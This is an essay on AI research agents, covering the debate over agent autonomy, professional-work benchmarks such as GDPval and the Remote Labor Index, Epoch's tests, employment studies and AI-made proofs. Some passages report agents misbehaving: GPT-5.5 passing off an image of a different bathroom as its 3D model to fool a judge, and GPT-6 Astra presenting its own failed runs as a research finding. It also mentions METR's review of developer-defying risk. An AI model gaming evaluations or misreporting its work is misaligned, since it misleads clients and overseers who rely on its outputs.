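Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers should never remove human control entirely. They published it more than a year before the attack on their company. They ranked systems by how much the model controls, from programs in which it only processes text to agents that write and run their own code without constraints. At each higher level the user gives up more control, and the possible harms grow. An agent that can move files can lose them, and one that can also write new programs can fail in ways its developers never considered. The paper accepts that agents are useful and recommends partly autonomous ones, with people keeping the final say.

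The developers respond that they can't find every problem in advance. Sun described ChatGPT agent as an "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a product, sees how people use it and improves it. Fulford expected that "there will be new things we uncover" after the release, and said OpenAI therefore needed reliable ways to detect and fix them. ShadowLeak supports this view up to a point, since outside researchers could study a public product and reported the flaw before any known attacker had used it. It also exposes a weakness, because gradual release works only if somebody notices the failures, and a customer whose data had leaked would probably never have known.

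Both sides want people to approve important steps, so they are closer on today's products than the title of Mitchell and Ghosh's paper suggests. They disagree about whether autonomy should have a permanent limit or increase as safeguards improve. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide. ChatGPT Work's unattended tasks are a move towards less oversight.

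How far to trust the safeguards depends on how much they are keeping the risk low now. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. The review covered only one company and concerned much larger disasters than a leaked inbox. Its conclusion still complicates the case for gradual release, because METR's measurements show those capabilities growing quickly.

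## Analysts, consultants and scientists

Fulford told the OpenAI Forum that Deep Research could write a report "at the level of a research analyst", and do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. She was comparing reports, and said much less about what would happen to the analysts. In July 2025, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital joked that the ChatGPT agent team was "automating us out of a job", then changed it to "elevating us out of a job". Fulford replied, "Elevating, yeah. Enhancing." Her reply is too brief to count as a forecast about employment, especially as Huang had supplied the word "elevating".

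Her colleagues were more definite. In the February interview with Sequoia Capital, the host Lauren Reeder paraphrased a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Deep Research would take over a single-digit percentage of the world's economically valuable tasks. Josh Tobin, a former consultant, estimated in reply that agents could save people 1% to 25% of their time, and soon afterwards said that no jobs were at risk.

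### Time, tasks and jobs

Altman was talking about tasks, while Tobin was talking about time and then jobs. These can change separately. An analyst who spends the afternoon correcting an agent's draft report has saved time, but the agent hasn't automated the task. Even if the agent does automate the task, the analyst may still have plenty of other work. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

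If ten analysts each save 10% of their week, they free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but their employer doesn't have to cut a job. The team could write more reports instead, which is roughly what Tobin expected. He suggested that an investor might research every possible start-up, not just those they had time to meet. That works if people want more research when it becomes cheaper, but a government department that needs one review of its computer system won't order a second just because the price has halved.

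The averages can also hide large differences between people. A few per cent of all tasks in the economy could fill most of the working day of a junior analyst who mainly collects figures for other people.

### The cost of checking

A simple model shows how much time an agent might save. Let H be the hours a report takes by hand, c the hours needed to check the agent's version, and f the share of reports so poor that the analyst has to start again. The average saving per report is:

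Saving = H(1 − f) − c

Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours to write by hand, and an agent's version takes an hour and a half to check. If the analyst has to redo a quarter of the agent's reports, the agent saves an average of 4.5 hours per report. If half need redoing, it saves 2.5 hours. If more than about 81% need redoing, the analyst would be faster without it.

The formula leaves out errors that nobody notices, so an analyst who stops checking seems to save the most time until a client finds a mistake.

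Time saved doesn't capture everything Fulford hoped for. She had heard from doctors who used Deep Research to help find a clinical trial for a patient. If a doctor would never have had time for that search, the agent saves no time and gives the doctor an extra report to read, but the patient benefits.

OpenAI made a similar calculation with real data in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), using 220 professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version in under five minutes, and graders preferred it to the human one 39% of the time. If experts redid the rest themselves, the average task would take about six hours, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the comparisons, would have slowed the experts down.

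But few employers would throw away all work that a seasoned professional could have done better. When other experts examined GPT-5's losing attempts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that 29%, the same arithmetic would cut the average to about three hours. So the saving depends heavily on how good the work has to be. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for failures such as a wrong diagnosis, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not include the cost of such mistakes in their estimates.

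### Two tests of professional work

GDPval is also the best-known test of whether AI can match professionals. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, covering 44 mostly digital occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. For the main results, other experts compared the work of a model and a professional without being told which was which. The paper's acknowledgements thank Fulford, among many others.

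*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results a few weeks later. The researchers collected 240 projects, most of them by buying completed work from freelancers, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
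|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Kind of work | Tasks from 44 occupations, including finance, law and administration | Freelance projects, many in design, architecture, video and audio |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later result | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

ChatGPT agent completed 1.3% of the freelance projects. It would have earned $520 out of a possible $143,991.

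Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents submitted corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and in one case an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. They did much better at writing reports and collecting data from websites, but the index contains little of either, so its low scores shouldn't reassure analysts much.

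Project length seems to matter less. GPT-5 and the other models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found no such decline on the freelance projects. Agents finished some long coding jobs in minutes but failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. This fits Fulford's remark to the Forum that hours are a poor guide to difficulty.

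Both tests also leave out a difficult part of professional work, finding out what the client wants. GDPval puts all the necessary context in the request, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also criticize GDPval, but for choosing occupations by their share of the economy when AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test concentrates on fields such as finance, law and chip design. This is a fair point about Fulford's forecast too, since an average over 44 occupations doesn't tell us much about market analysts.

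Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. For the newer tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A client, however, would care only that more of the work was usable.

The center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different bathroom, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

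### Research and consulting in practice

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has run a test much closer to the work Fulford had in mind. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, including short research reports, data tools and experiment designs. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

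The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that their colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't show that Epoch could hand over 65% of its work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. This mistake is hard to catch by checking citations because the numbers are real and only the interpretation is wrong.

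Hong and colleagues had dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leading ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So at one demanding employer, even the best models still fell short of Fulford's "research analyst" 20 months after she made the comparison. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, and a less exacting employer might be happy with much of what the models produced.

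Some consultants have already delivered AI-assisted work with serious mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department on a system used to penalise welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The Associated Press reported that October that the firm had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

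GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, and Deloitte didn't say that it had caused the errors, so the case doesn't show how accurate research agents are. But it does show that the formula leaves out checking, since any time Deloitte saved looked like a pure gain until an outsider checked the work.

### Employment so far

The most worrying data on jobs concern young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. In the first version, from August 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others. A November update put the decline at 16%. Employment among older workers in the same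 occupations had held steady or grown, and the losses were concentrated where people used AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

The main objection is that the decline began in late 2022, when chatbots were new and fairly weak, interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole company at once, and the pattern remained when they left out technology firms. But a company could still have had other reasons to stop hiring junior programmers in particular.

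In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and lawyers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, which is near the bottom of Tobin's range.

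The Danish study is limited by its data, which stop in 2024, before Deep Research existed. Its averages could also miss a fall in entry-level hiring, because they leave out graduates who never get the job. The two studies can therefore both be right. If employers adjust by hiring fewer beginners, existing employees' pay might not change for years.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a later American study by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find signs that young people were being hired less often into exposed occupations, although the result was barely statistically significant. Tobin's claim that no jobs were at risk looks too confident now, at least for people looking for their first job. None of these studies isolates the effect of research agents, so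 we can't tell from them how much of the change, if any, comes from products like Fulford's.

Agents may also become able to do far more of this work. Before Epoch ran its larger test, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand his own job over to AI. Hong and colleagues report that the AI failed every task, but that Ho forecast this would change by the end of the decade. This is one person's forecast about what AI will be able to do in one job, not about whether Epoch will still want to employ him.

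### From literature reviews to discoveries

Fulford was cautious about what Deep Research could do in science. In February 2025 she told Sequoia Capital that it could produce some new insights from what it read, but was "not making new scientific discoveries yet". A month later she argued to the OpenAI Forum that original research depends on being able to summarise earlier work, though she didn't claim that this ability was enough to make discoveries.

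An embarrassing episode that October showed how different the two can be. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of unsolved problems Paul Erdős left behind. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Bloom objected that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems, one of them about twenty years earlier. Weil deleted his post.

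This was still useful. Mathematicians describe the same idea in different terms, and a solution may be a side remark in a paper about something else, so a search for obvious keywords will miss it. GPT-5 had found existing solutions, as a research agent is supposed to do, and Weil had mistaken them for new discoveries.

A real solution came within three months of Weil's announcement. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 728, and Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, turned it into a form that a computer could check. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously by AI. People later searched the literature and found similar results with similar methods, but not this one. Their search established that GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was new, which Weil's announcement had not done for its own claim.

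By the autumn, AI was proving much bigger results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of the forces between subatomic particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI had not yet released it. A computer check can establish that a proof is correct but not whether its central idea came from an old paper, so how much literature search contributed is unknown.

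These proofs made Fulford's "not yet" out of date within two years, but they are a poor test of her argument. Language models train on a vast amount of published mathematics, so even a model that never browses the web builds on earlier work. Only a system that makes discoveries in a field it can't summarise would refute her, and none of these cases is close to that.

It is less clear that better research agents made the discoveries possible. The success in mathematics may owe more to training on problems a computer can check than to skill at literature reviews. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker. An agent might find every published trial of a drug and notice a pattern everyone had missed, but doctors would still have to test the idea on patients.
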